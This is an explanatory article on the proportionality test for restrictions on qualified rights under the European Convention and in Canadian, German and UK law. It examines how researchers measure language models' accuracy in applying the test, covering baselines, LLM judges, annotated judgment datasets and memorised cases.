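# How accurately language models apply the proportionality test to restrictions on rights

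## Qualified rights and the steps of the proportionality test

The proportionality test is a series of questions that courts use to decide whether a state's restriction of a human right is justified. Most human rights treaties and constitutions let governments ban marches, intercept letters and fine newspapers under certain conditions. Under the test, courts ask, in order, whether the restriction has a basis in law, what its purpose is, whether it helps achieve that purpose, whether a milder measure would help as much, and whether the gain is worth the harm to the right. Some version of these questions is used by courts in Germany, Canada, the United Kingdom and many other countries, and by the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

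Language models will write a proportionality analysis on request, but it is hard to tell from reading it whether it is accurate, because a fluent answer can skip one of the test's questions or answer one under the heading of another. Most experiments that grade models step by step use Strasbourg cases about free expression and assembly.

### Limitation clauses and the classes of rights

A limitation clause is the part of a rights provision that sets out when and why the state may restrict the right. Article 10 of the Convention has a typical one. Its first paragraph gives everyone freedom of expression, and its second allows the state to impose "formalities, conditions, restrictions or penalties" on expression if these are "prescribed by law" and "necessary in a democratic society", and if they serve a purpose on a closed list. The listed purposes are protecting national security, territorial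 integrity and public safety; preventing disorder or crime; protecting health, morals and other people's reputation or rights; preventing the disclosure of confidential information; and maintaining the authority and impartiality of the judiciary. Sparing a minister embarrassment is not a listed purpose, so a state that suppresses a pamphlet for that reason must find another justification or lose the case. Other articles have different lists.

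Nearly the whole test comes from those few phrases in Article 10. The legality question comes from "prescribed by law", the question about aims comes from the list of permitted aims, and everything else comes from "necessary in a democratic society". Article 10 does not contain the word "proportionate"; the Strasbourg judges read it into "necessary".

Freedom of expression is therefore a qualified right, meaning that the state may restrict it, under stated conditions, for reasons of public or private interest. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the Canadian limitation clause, lists four Convention articles with such clauses: Article 8 on privacy, Article 9 on thought, conscience and religion, Article 10 on expression, and Article 11 on assembly and association.

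Unlike the qualified rights, the right to liberty is what lawyers call a limited right. Article 5 of the Convention lists the situations in which a state may detain somebody, such as a prison sentence after conviction or an arrest on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and any other detention is a violation even if it is useful. Freedom from torture, under Article 3, is an absolute right, so no aim can justify restricting it. A model that weighs the benefits of torture against the harm is applying the wrong test, however carefully it does so.

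Some legal systems have one general limitation clause that covers every right, such as section 1 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the similar section 36 of South Africa's Bill of Rights. The United States Bill of Rights has no such clause. Germany's constitution attaches clauses to most rights, and where a right lacks one, the state may still defend a restriction by pointing to a competing constitutional value, as Niels Petersen explains in his chapter of *The Principle of Proportionality in Asia, Europe, and North America*, edited by Imparato, Pfersmann and Giorgini Pignatiello (2026). Human dignity is the exception, since most German lawyers treat it as absolute.

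### The four stages, and a ban on leaflets

The state must first show that the restriction meets the requirement of legality, which means it is based on law that is accessible, foreseeable and has safeguards against arbitrary use. If the state shows this, the four-stage test begins.

1. Legitimate aim: the state must be pursuing a purpose for which the applicable clause permits it to restrict the right.
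2. Suitability: the measure must be capable of advancing that aim.
3. Necessity: there must be no less restrictive measure that would achieve the aim as well.
4. Balancing, which lawyers also call proportionality in the strict sense: the benefit of the measure must justify the harm it does to the right.

Suppose a city council bans leafleting within 100 metres of the central station, with a fine of €200. The council says that people stopping to take leaflets clog the exits and that someone will eventually get hurt. A tenants' group that used to leaflet there every morning challenges the ban in court.

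The ban clearly restricts the group's expression, so the judge turns to legality. The ban passes this step because the council has published the by-law, a statute gives the council power to regulate the area, and 100 metres is a precise distance. If the by-law had said only "near the station" and left each police officer to decide what "near" meant, the ban might have failed here. The stated aim is public safety, which is on the Article 10 list, though council minutes full of complaints about the tenants' group would cast doubt on whether that was the real aim. The ban also passes the suitability step easily, because the measure only has to help achieve the aim, and fewer people will stop in front of the doors if no one is handing out leaflets there.

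The necessity step is harder. The tenants suggest a smaller zone, a ten-metre strip in front of the exits. If the strip would keep the exits as clear as the present ban does, the ban fails and the judge can stop. But if the council proves that the crowd regularly backs up beyond ten metres, so that the strip would work slightly less well, this alternative does not defeat the ban. Unless the tenants have a better one, the judge moves on to balancing. There the judge weighs how much safer the extra ninety metres make the station against the harm of closing the one place where the group can reach commuters, and could easily find that the added safety does not justify the ban.

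The ten-metre strip in this example matters at both the necessity and balancing stages. At the necessity stage, the judge asks whether the strip would work as well as the wider ban, and even a small shortfall rules it out. At the balancing stage, the same shortfall counts against the council because it means the wider ban achieves little more than the strip would. Someone who merges the two stages will tend to miss one of these points.

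### From the Prussian police to Bank Mellat

German administrative courts, notably the Prussian higher administrative court, first used the test in the late nineteenth century to limit the discretion that statutes gave the police. After the Second World War the Federal Constitutional Court adopted it for reviewing restrictions on fundamental rights, which, on Petersen's account in Imparato and colleagues, is still its most important use. German judges ask the four questions in the order given above. They accept any aim that is not self-serving or contrary to explicit constitutional values, and they regard balancing as the core of the test.

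Canada's version of the proportionality test comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Section 1 of the Charter, then four years old, allowed only limits that the state could show to be "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society", but it gave judges very little guidance on how to decide a case. David Oakes was charged with possessing a narcotic for the purpose of trafficking. The Narcotic Control Act required courts to presume that anyone in possession meant to traffic unless he proved otherwise. The judges held that this violated Oakes's right to be presumed innocent, and then considered whether the violation was justified under section 1.

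Chief Justice Dickson's judgment has two branches. The first concerns the objective: is it important enough to override a constitutional right? Canadian lawyers now ask whether it is "pressing and substantial". The second branch concerns the means, and it has three parts:

- Is the measure rationally connected to the objective, and free of arbitrariness and unfairness?
- Does it impair the right as little as possible?
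- Are its effects in proportion to the objective?

Simon Fraser University's summary of the case adds that, for the last of these, the more severe the harmful effects, the more important the objective has to be. The presumption against Oakes failed on rational connection. Curbing the drug trade was important enough, but the judges thought it irrational to infer that someone with a small quantity of drugs meant to sell them. Later that year, in *R. v. Edwards Books and Art*, the court relaxed the second part of the test on means. Parliament does not have to find the perfect measure, and as Department of Justice Canada explains, it only has to choose one within a range of reasonable options.

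The authorities listed in the headnote to *Oakes* include American and English cases and material on the European Convention, but no German decision. They therefore do not support the view that the Canadian test came directly from the German one, although the questions in the two tests are very similar.

The leading British statement of the test comes from a case about a bank. In October 2009 the Treasury ordered everyone in the UK financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The bank put its lost revenue at about US$25 million a year. The statute behind the order said that any such requirement must be proportionate to the risk, and in the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013) Lord Sumption set out what a court should ask:

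- Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
- Is the measure rationally connected to the objective?
- Could the government have used a less intrusive measure?
- Considering all this and the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

Read literally, the third question is too strict, because there is nearly always a less intrusive measure, even if it is only doing nothing. Later British judgments avoid this problem by adding a condition about effectiveness. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025), a commentary on a sanctions case, reports that the majority confirmed a version of the four-part test in which a less intrusive measure counts only if it would not compromise the aim. The UK Supreme Court also quoted Lord Sumption's own wording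 in that judgment, so a model could pick up either version.

The first question also varies. British and Canadian judges ask whether the aim is important enough, while German judges ask only whether it is legitimate. REDRESS's *UK Supreme Court Rules Sanctions Proportionality briefing paper* (2025) describes the government as pursuing "a legitimate goal" in its plain-language account of the British test. That wording is fine for a general reader, but it omits the question of whether the goal is important enough.

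Bank Mellat won by five votes to four on the substance of the order, with Lord Reed in the minority, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013). The majority endorsed Lord Reed's statement of the four questions but disagreed with him about the answers. Anyone marking a model's analysis against a court's result has to account for cases like this one, in which a competent application of the test could have gone either way.

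### Two lists of four

The Strasbourg court also uses a four-step test, but its steps are different. Its judges ask in turn whether there has been an interference with the right, whether the interference was lawful, whether it pursued a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The last step covers suitability, necessity and balancing.

| Question | Four-stage test | European Court's four steps |
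|---|---|---|
| Did the state restrict the right at all? | Settled beforehand | Step 1: interference |
| Does the restriction rest on proper law? | Settled beforehand, as legality | Step 2: lawfulness |
| Does it serve a permitted purpose? | Stage 1: legitimate aim | Step 3: legitimate aim |
| Can it advance that purpose? | Stage 2: suitability | Step 4: necessity in a democratic society |
| Would a milder measure do as well? | Stage 3: necessity | Step 4 |
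| Does the benefit justify the harm? | Stage 4: balancing | Step 4 |

Much of the confusion about "the four steps" comes from treating these as one list. The word "necessity" adds to it, because it names one narrow question in the middle column and a group of three in the right-hand one. Even specialists blur the difference. In the introduction to their book, Imparato and colleagues group the European Court with the German and Canadian courts as bodies that ask about aim, suitability, necessity and strict proportionality in sequence. That fairly describes what Strasbourg judges may take into account, but it is less accurate about how they set out their reasons. They more often ask whether there was a "pressing social need" for the interference, whether it was proportionate to the aim, and whether the state's reasons were relevant and sufficient, and they do not always look for milder alternatives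 as a separate step.

"Proportionality" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean the whole test or only the last stage. Davide Paris, in another chapter of the same book, describes a 2023 case in which the Italian Constitutional Court upheld compulsory COVID-19 vaccination for health workers. The court called the measure "not disproportionate", first of all because no equally suitable alternative was available at the time, which is a finding of necessity. The German court had weighed much the same considerations in a case about a similar law a year earlier, but sorted them under the four separate headings.

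A model that answers a question about Article 10 with interference, lawfulness, aim and necessity in a democratic society has given the correct Strasbourg list. A marker using the four-stage test might record suitability and balancing as missing because neither has its own heading. A marker could also make the opposite mistake and give full credit to an answer that has all four Strasbourg headings but doesn't address, under necessity, whether a less restrictive measure would have worked.

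### Language models, prompts and judges

A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers. In a legal experiment, it usually contains the facts of a case and a question, and sometimes a list of steps to follow. "Did the state violate Article 10?" and "Apply each stage of the proportionality test to these facts" could both be prompts for the same case, but only the second specifies the steps the answer should contain.

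An experiment can easily produce thousands of pages of answers, and having lawyers mark them is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use an LLM judge, which is a large language model that grades another model's answers. The judge typically receives an answer and a set of criteria and returns a score. If the criteria mix up the two lists of four, the scores will reflect the same mistake.

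Judges have also started to use these systems, mostly for peripheral parts of a judgment. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT about an autistic child's exemption from medical fees and included the replies in his ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed that case in 2024 and allowed judges to use such tools to support their reasoning, but not to replace it. In England Lord Justice Birss said in 2023 that he had used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law he already knew well, and had put the paragraph in a judgment. In December 2024 Brazil's Supreme Federal Court introduced its own system, MARIA, which drafts case reports and summaries of decisions for judges and their staff to check.

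## What counts as a correct application of the test

Applying the proportionality test accurately can mean four different things, and a language model can do well on one and badly on the rest.

- Outcome accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's finding of violation or no violation matches the court's.
- Step occurrence is whether a required step appears in the model's answer at all, whatever its quality.
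- Step quality is how good the reasoning under each step is: whether it asks the question that belongs there, uses the facts that matter and reaches a conclusion.
- Correct consequence is whether the answer does what the result of a step requires. If a restriction has no basis in law, there is a violation and the case is over, however good the state's reasons were.

Take the station leaflet ban again, in the version where the by-law says only "near the station" and lets each police officer decide what that means. Suppose a court has held that this by-law is too vague to count as law and has found a violation. A model gives the following (invented) answer:

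> The ban interferes with the group's expression. The by-law does not define "near", so nobody can know in advance where leafleting is an offence, and the ban is therefore not prescribed by law. The ban pursues public safety. It keeps the exits clear, and no smaller zone would work as well. The tenants can still leaflet elsewhere, so the ban is proportionate and there is no violation.

This answer includes every step, so it gets full marks for step occurrence, and its reasoning about legality is good. But it should have stopped at the second sentence and found a violation. Instead, it continues and reaches the wrong outcome.

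If the answer instead ended with "the fine of €200 is too high, so there is a violation", its outcome would match the court's, and anyone who counts only outcomes would mark it as correct. It would still be bad advice, because a council that followed it would cut the fine to €20 and keep the vague by-law.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent Article 10 judgments. One of them, *Tergek v Türkiye*, concerned printed material sent to a prisoner. The model wrote that its analysis "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful", but continued to the later steps, even though an unlawful interference is already a violation. The researchers found this mistake by reading the answer, because the experiment scored whether each step occurred, the quality of each step and the outcome, but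 not whether the model drew the right consequence from a step.

Raina and colleagues also checked whether better reasoning went with correct outcomes. Three law students rated each step from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the Court's own assessment. Answers with the right outcome averaged 4.27 and answers with the wrong one 4.20, a correlation of only 0.08. The outcome was therefore no guide to the quality of the reasoning in these cases, but the study could easily have missed a modest link because it had only 22 cases and most ratings were near the top of the scale.

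### The majority baseline

Outcome accuracy is the easiest of the four to measure and the easiest to misread. Suppose a researcher collects 100 judgments, and the court found a violation in 80 of them. A program that prints "violation" every time, without looking at the facts, gets 80% right. This figure is the majority baseline, the outcome accuracy that anyone can obtain by always giving the most common answer. A model that also scores 80% may have learned nothing about the law, or it may have learned quite a lot:

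| System (invented) | Violations it gets right, of 80 | Non-violations it gets right, of 20 | Outcome accuracy | Average of the two success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "violation" | 80 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Model A | 68 | 12 | 80% | 72.5% |
| Model B | 80 | 2 | 82% | 55% |

Model A often classifies justified restrictions correctly, but its outcome accuracy does not reflect this. Model B has the highest outcome accuracy of the three models, but it correctly classifies only two of the twenty cases in which the restriction was justified. The last column shows the difference between the two models because it gives violations and non-violations equal weight.

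In the experiment by Raina and colleagues, always answering "violation" would have been right in 77% of cases. GPT-5.4 scored 77% with two of the three prompts and got one more case right with the third. These scores are therefore no evidence that the model can predict the Court's decisions.

The baseline also depends on the proportion of violations in the collection. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, compiled 15,221 European Court cases with a violation and 1,573 without, so always answering "violation" would score about 91%. For their experiments they used equal numbers of each, which lowers the baseline to 50%. An accuracy of 75% would therefore be poor on the full collection but respectable on the balanced one.

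Many cases labelled as non-violations in older datasets are mislabelled. A dataset that Chalkidis and colleagues released in 2019 labels 5,263 cases as non-violations, but only 1,143 of them are. Most of the others were inadmissible: the European Court of Human Rights turned the application away without deciding whether anyone's rights had been violated, for instance because the applicant had not first used the remedies available in their own country. A model could score well on those cases by learning to spot procedural defects, which is unrelated to proportionality. In the dataset's 2021 successor, 1,005 of the 1,045 cases labelled as non-violations are labelled correctly.

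### The judgment as an answer key

A court's own reasoning is the obvious model answer for marking the steps, but it is a poor one in some respects, because judges write to decide the dispute in front of them and have no reason to dwell on points that nobody contests. In *Tergek*, the Court dealt with lawfulness briefly and accepted that the interference had a legal basis, since the parties did not dispute it. Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the facts and the relevant national law but not the parties' submissions, so its input did not show that this point was undisputed. It therefore analysed a question that the Court had no need to examine, and the markers compared its answer with the Court's.

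The facts also come from the judgment. Judges write them up after hearing both sides, when they at least largely know which facts will matter. A lawyer advising the tenants' group before the trial would have to work from council minutes and contradictory accounts of how far the crowd backs up, whereas a model in an experiment gets a statement in which a court has already resolved the contradictions. If the statement mentions that the crowd regularly reaches beyond ten metres, this is probably because the distance mattered to the decision. Good results on such material may therefore overstate how well a model would do with a real case file.

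Even in a fairly orthodox application of the test, a court may not treat each step separately. *Classifying proportionality* (Lüders and Stohlmann, 2024) reprints an example from the German Federal Constitutional Court about a Hessian rule that only people with certain qualifications could submit building plans. The court applies the test in ten sentences. It spends the first three on the aim, then declares the rule both suitable and necessary in the fourth, which is all it says about suitability. In the fifth it adds that no milder rule with the same effect is apparent, and it uses the remaining five for the balancing.

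In some other judgments in their sample, the test omits one or more of the four stages or is not divided into stages at all. The shortest tests are a single sentence, often one that only states that the measure is proportionate, while one test is 314 sentences long.

Legal scholars have made the same complaint about the theory. De Hert (2024), in *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities*, argues that academics often present what courts ought to do with the test as a description of what they do. In his view, unstructured judgments are abundant, and scholars disregard them as badly reasoned. Petersen's criticism, in *Alexy and the "German" Model of Proportionality*, is milder. He finds that Robert Alexy, whose theory of constitutional rights is among the best-known defences of balancing, gives an only partly accurate reconstruction of the German court's case law.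 Neither author measures how often courts skip steps, but the labelled judgments described below allow a rough estimate for one step in Strasbourg.

Marking a model only against the judgment can penalise it for working through all four stages when the court did not, while marking only against the textbook test would sometimes fail the court itself. A sensible compromise is to use the legal test to check whether each step is present, and to compare a step's quality with the judgment only where the judges gave reasons on it. Where they passed over a step because nobody disputed it, the marker has to assess the model's reasoning independently.

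### Two collections of labelled judgments

Two groups of researchers have marked where each part of the test appears in large numbers of judgments. *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (Habernal, Faber and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger European Court collection. Over twelve months, six law students labelled 15,205 passages in 373 decisions, mostly about private and family life under Article 8, with a smaller number about Article 7, which forbids punishment without law. Each passage has one label for who is arguing (the Court, the applicant, the state and so on) and another for the type of argument, such as an appeal to precedent or a textual interpretation.

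Four of the sixteen argument types are parts of the proportionality test: legal basis, legitimate purpose, suitability, and a combined category for necessity and proportionality in the strict sense. Habernal and colleagues merged the last two because the Court doesn't strictly distinguish them. This was a reasonable way to describe Strasbourg judgments, but nobody can use the collection to check whether a model confuses the two.

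| Label | Passages in the collection | F1 score of their best overall model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 513 | 49.6 |
| Legitimate purpose | 271 | 73.7 |
| Suitability | 25 | 0 |
| Necessity/proportionality | 1,958 | 56.6 |

The F1 score combines precision (the share of the words the model labeled that deserved the label) and recall (the share of the words deserving the label that the model found). A perfect score is 100. The scores here exclude the first word of each passage, which the researchers scored separately. The zero for suitability is weak evidence of how well the model identifies it, because the test set contained only one suitability passage, twenty words long, and the whole collection had only 25 to learn from.

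The 25 passages labelled as suitability come from at most 25 of the 373 decisions, or under 7%. The real share of cases in which the judges considered suitability is probably higher. Each passage could have only one argument label, so a remark about suitability within a discussion of necessity may have gone under the combined category or under "application to the concrete case", which covers more than half of all passages. Some of the Article 7 cases would also not call for the test at all. But it is safe to say that Strasbourg judges seldom treat suitability as a separate question, so a marker who expects a paragraph on it is not following the Court's practice.

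Lüders and Stohlmann labelled the German judgments sentence by sentence, with separate labels for necessity and balancing. They drew 300 decisions at random from those that the court's two senates published between 1951 and 2021. Of the 245 decisions that reached the merits, 60 contained a proportionality test. Sentences from those tests made up about 12% of all the sentences on the merits.

They then trained several programs to detect whether a sentence belonged to a proportionality test, without having to identify the stage of the test. The majority baseline, which always answers "no", is right 87.2% of the time but finds none of the proportionality sentences. The best model reached 90.5% accuracy but found only 48% of them.

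Hand-written rules based on words like "proportionality" and other typical phrasing found only 11% of the relevant sentences, although the sentences they flagged were usually correct. Judges often carry out a step without naming it. In the building-plans case, the words "suitable" and "necessary" appear, but the discussions of the aim and of balancing are not labelled in this way. Searching a model's answer for the names of the steps will likewise miss steps that the model carries out without naming, and will also give credit for steps that it names but does not apply.

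All these scores are now out of date. Both groups trained small models from the BERT family to label text, and these models do not write legal analyses as current language models do. The task was also different, since recognising a passage in which a judge balances interests is very different from balancing the interests in a new case. The labels themselves are still useful because they record in detail how judges set out the test.

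### Disagreement among lawyers

The labels also show how closely trained people agree on where a step begins and ends. Thirteen people who had studied German law for at least four semesters labelled the constitutional judgments in three rounds. Lüders and Stohlmann measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| What the annotators had to identify | First round | Third round |
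|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Suitability | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Necessity | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Balancing | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Proportionality, but no particular stage | 0.02 | 0.28 |

In the first round, the annotators agreed about the aim barely more often than if they had guessed. By the third round, after the researchers had adjusted the instructions and the annotators had gained experience, agreement was higher on all four stages. It was lowest on suitability. It was highest on necessity, perhaps because the annotators could look for something concrete, any discussion of less intrusive measures. Experts settled the remaining disagreements to produce a final version. The published dataset, *Verhältnismäßigkeit* (German for "proportionality"), also includes each annotator's labels, so researchers can check whether a model makes mistakes where the annotators disagreed.

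Annotators agreed more on the European Court collection. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which uses a similar scale, was about 0.7 in the first round and mostly above 0.8 later. Even so, when legal experts examined the model's errors, they found many that nobody could have classified with confidence from the single paragraph the model had seen. In some cases, they thought the model's label was more convincing than the official one.

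Grading the quality of a reasoning step is harder than judging whether the step is present. The three law students who marked GPT-5.4's answers agreed about whether a step was present in 97% of cases. Their quality ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but agreement fell to 0.09 once Raina and colleagues corrected for chance. They attribute the drop to ratings crowding at the top of the scale, because if nearly everything gets a 4 or a 5, graders will often agree by chance. This explanation is correct, but the crowding also means that the ratings cannot reliably separate a good answer from a slightly better one. LLM judges do not solve the problem, since their scores match the students' only weakly.

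In their main experiment, Namazov and colleagues trained a model to predict violations and used two techniques to extract the words in each case that had most influenced its prediction. They then asked a legal expert whether the extracts supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to justify it. The extracts failed on both counts in nine cases out of ten with one technique and in seven out of ten with the other. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". These failures may be partly due to the extraction techniques rather than the model's grasp of the case, and the model was of the older BERT type. Still, it predicted outcomes fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.77 on the balanced collection, while the expert could seldom find an acceptable legal reason in the extracts.

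The evidence about disagreement between lawyers comes from the training phase of the same project, when several experts judged whether individual extracts supported the finding. Their agreement was 0.73 for one technique and 0.53 for the other. The experts rejected more than 90% of the extracts, so these scores are weak evidence of how they would judge competent reasoning.

Even experts disagree about how to apply the test, as the five-to-four split in *Bank Mellat* showed. Raina and colleagues list ambiguity and subjectivity among the reasons a prediction can be wrong without revealing a flaw in the model, citing Xu and colleagues (2023) on subjectivity. A fair experiment would report how often qualified people agree on the same cases, because we cannot reasonably expect a model to agree with lawyers more often than they agree with each other.

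### Memorised judgments

The European Court publishes its judgments in HUDOC, a free online database, so a model's training data may include the judgment that a researcher later uses to evaluate it. The model can then produce the right answer from memory without applying the proportionality test.

If a model has memorised 40 of 100 test cases and gets all of them right, and gets 36 of the other 60 right (60%), it will score 76%, but a lawyer can expect it to be right on only 60% of new cases. Memorisation can also raise the other three measures, because a model that remembers the judgment can reproduce the Court's steps, the facts the Court relied on and where it stopped.

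Raina and colleagues noticed in early trials that models had memorised cases, especially famous ones, so they used only judgments published from April 2025 onwards. Roughly half of these could still be in GPT-5.4's training data, which extends to the end of August 2025. They expect the effect to be small, because few people have discussed such recent judgments. But the test cases soon need replacing, because newer models usually have newer training data. Researchers then have to wait for the Court to decide more cases or test a model that is already out of date.

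Another way to check whether a model is applying the test is to change a fact that decided the case. If the by-law in the leaflet judgment is changed to say "within 100 metres" instead of "near the station", it is no longer vague. A model that applies the test should then find that the by-law meets the requirement of legality. A model that is reciting the old judgment will probably still call it vague.

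## Legality and legitimate aim

A restriction can fail the legality step because it rests on a vague by-law, but even one based on a detailed statute can fail, since the European Court of Human Rights examines the quality of the law as well as its existence. If the restriction passes, the court asks whether its purpose is among those listed in the relevant clause. States very rarely lose on that question.

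### What counts as law

Legality has four requirements:

- Basis in domestic law: some rule of national law must authorise the restriction.
- Accessibility: people must be able to find out which rules apply to them.
- Foreseeability: the rules must be precise enough for people to predict, to a reasonable degree and with legal advice if necessary, what will follow from their actions.
- Safeguards: the law must limit officials' discretion clearly enough to protect people against arbitrary use.

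The European Court of Human Rights defined accessibility and foreseeability in *Case of the Sunday Times v. the United Kingdom (No. 1)* (1979). The newspaper wanted to publish an article about thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects, while claims against Distillers, which had sold it in Britain, were pending. The English courts banned the article as contempt of court. The law of contempt was common law, which judges develop case by case, and the European Court held that such unwritten law counts as law.

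The newspaper also argued that the House of Lords, then the highest British court, had relied on a new principle against publishing material that prejudges the issues in a pending case. The Strasbourg judges had "certain doubts" about how precisely English law had stated this principle. But a standard legal encyclopedia contained passages to the same effect, and the editor had said in a sworn statement that his lawyers told him this article differed from the earlier ones because it included evidence about liability. He could therefore foresee a risk, which was enough to meet the legality requirement.

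In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom*, the publication ban passed the legality and legitimate aim steps but failed on necessity. Judge Evrigenis voted with the majority on the result, but wrote in a separate opinion that the ban was not "prescribed by law". A dataset that records only outcomes would not show this disagreement.

In *Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2008), by contrast, the government's power to intercept communications had an undisputed basis in statute, but the statute failed the legality test. Three organisations complained that the British government had intercepted their calls, faxes and emails at a facility in Capenhurst between 1990 and 1997. The Interception of Communications Act 1985 let a minister issue warrants covering any type of communication between the United Kingdom and other countries, and the government accepted that it could in principle have intercepted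 the communications of anyone who sent or received a message outside the British Islands. The judges called this discretion "virtually unfettered".

The Act also required the minister to make "arrangements" so that officials examined only the material he had certified. The government said these included staff training, a record of every request and a rule that the official who wanted material could not intercept it himself. An independent commissioner reviewed the arrangements every year and was satisfied with them, but the government never published them and the commissioner could not reveal what they were, so his approval did not make the law more accessible. The government argued that publication would endanger security, but the judges pointed out that Germany had put comparable rules in a statute, and they unanimously found a violation.

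A model could easily get this case wrong, because the Act has numbered sections and a warrant procedure, and the government's description of its safeguards is reassuring. The model has to check whether the public could read those safeguards. In *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom*, which concerned the screening of prisoners' letters, the judges had held that a state can rely on internal instructions only to the extent that the people affected know what is in them. They also gave "in accordance with the law" in Article 8 the same meaning as "prescribed by law" in Article 10, so the same test applies under both articles.

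Foreseeability has a special meaning in cases about secret surveillance, because the state obviously does not have to warn suspects that it is about to listen. A model that failed every surveillance law on this ground would also be wrong. According to the judges in *Liberty*, the law should instead set out six things:

- the offences that can lead to interception
- the categories of people whose communications officials may intercept
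- a time limit
- the procedure for examining, using and storing the material
- the precautions for passing it on
- the circumstances in which officials must erase or destroy it

### What follows when legality fails

The state has to pass every step, so if it fails on legality there is a violation, and the judges do not need to consider the later steps. In *Liberty* the applicants argued that the interception was disproportionate, and the government replied at length about terrorism. The judges found that the interception was not in accordance with the law and declared a violation without deciding either point. A state that passes the legality step can still lose at a later one, as the British government did in *Sunday Times*.

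A model goes wrong when it treats unlawfulness as one factor to weigh against others. Here is a constructed example:

> The rules for storing recordings were unpublished, so the interception was probably unlawful. However, the terrorist threat was grave and few officials had access to the recordings. On balance, there is no violation.

The gravity of the threat is relevant to necessity, but it cannot make an unpublished rule public. The word "probably" does not save the answer either. Let *p* be the probability that the restriction fails legality, and *q* the probability that it fails a later step if it passes legality. Then:

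P(violation) = *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*

If *p* is 70% and *q* is only 10%, the probability of a violation is 73%. Anyone who thinks a measure is "probably unlawful" must put *p* above 50%, so they should predict a violation however well the state does on balancing. GPT-5.4's answer in *Tergek v Türkiye*, described earlier, has the same flaw.

Discussing the later steps after finding that a law fails the legality requirement is not in itself a mistake. Lawyers often argue in the alternative because they do not know which argument the judges will accept, and a model advising a client could sensibly do the same. It would have to say that there is a violation if the law fails the legality requirement, and that the necessity analysis matters only if the law passes. A marker should therefore check whether the conclusion follows from the finding on legality, and should not deduct marks just because the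 answer discusses later steps.

The order of the steps is also less strict in surveillance cases. *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) was about the interception of mobile phone calls. The Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian organisation, explains in *Secret surveillance in Russia violates the right to privacy* that, again, nobody disputed that the interception had a basis in national law. The problems included the police's direct technical access to all mobile communications and a law that was not clear enough about when the authorities could use secret surveillance. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, reports that the judges examined lawfulness and necessity together because adequate safeguards against abuse are relevant to both. An answer that merges the two steps in such a case therefore follows the Court's approach, but a finding of no violation would still be wrong if the safeguards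 are inadequate.

### Which aims each clause permits

The table compares the limitation clauses of four Convention articles with Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. "Not by name" means the clause does not mention the aim, but a state could probably bring the aim under a broader phrase.

| Aim | Article 8(2), private life | Article 9(2), religion | Article 10(2), expression | Article 11(2), assembly | Covenant, Article 19(3), expression |
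|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by name |
| Territorial integrity | No | No | Yes | No | Not by name |
| Economic well-being of the country | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Preventing disorder or crime | Yes | As "public order" | Yes | Yes | As "public order" |
| Health or morals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
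| Rights of others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reputation of others | Not by name | Not by name | Yes | Not by name | Yes |
| Protecting confidential information | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Authority and impartiality of the judiciary | No | No | Yes | No | Not by name |

The aims that can justify a restriction differ between articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the differences can decide a case. In *Nolan and K. v. Russia*, Russia had excluded a foreign religious activist and defended the decision solely on grounds of national security. Articles 8, 10 and 11 list national security as a permitted aim, but Article 9 does not, so the judges found a violation. Article 9 does list "public safety", but the government had not relied on it. Orcan (2022) discusses the case in *Legitimate Aims, Illegitimate Aims and the E.Ct.H.R*, a study of the judgments that states lost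 because of their aims.

Of the five lists of legitimate aims, only the one for privacy includes economic well-being. The 1985 Act in *Liberty* allowed officials to read intercepted messages to protect the British economy, a legitimate aim under Article 8. If a journalist had complained under Article 10 that the same interception exposed her sources, the government would have needed another aim.

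A respectable aim can also be missing from the list of legitimate aims. In *Karajanov v. the Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia*, a state commission published its finding that a man had collaborated with the former regime's security service before the finding was final. The government said that this gave the public access to the documents and let people scrutinise the commission's work. The judges could not fit either purpose under any aim in Article 8(2). A model that checks only whether openness is good would probably accept both purposes.

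### Why states rarely lose on the aim

Orcan found at least 111 judgments up to November 2020 in which the Court held that a restriction had no legitimate aim. That is less than 1% of the more than 15,000 violations the Court had found over roughly sixty years. The share would be higher among cases where the Court had to consider the aim, because many violations concern matters such as slow trials, where the question does not arise. The number is still small, and some of the standard commentaries cite far fewer such violations. One mentions four and another only one.

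One reason is that the lists of legitimate aims are broad. Almost any restriction protects somebody's rights or prevents some kind of disorder, and a government's lawyers can choose which aim to cite after the event. Rejecting the stated aim may also mean telling a government that it has misrepresented its motives, which requires evidence and causes more friction than finding the measure excessive. The Court has described its check of the aim as "quite succinct".

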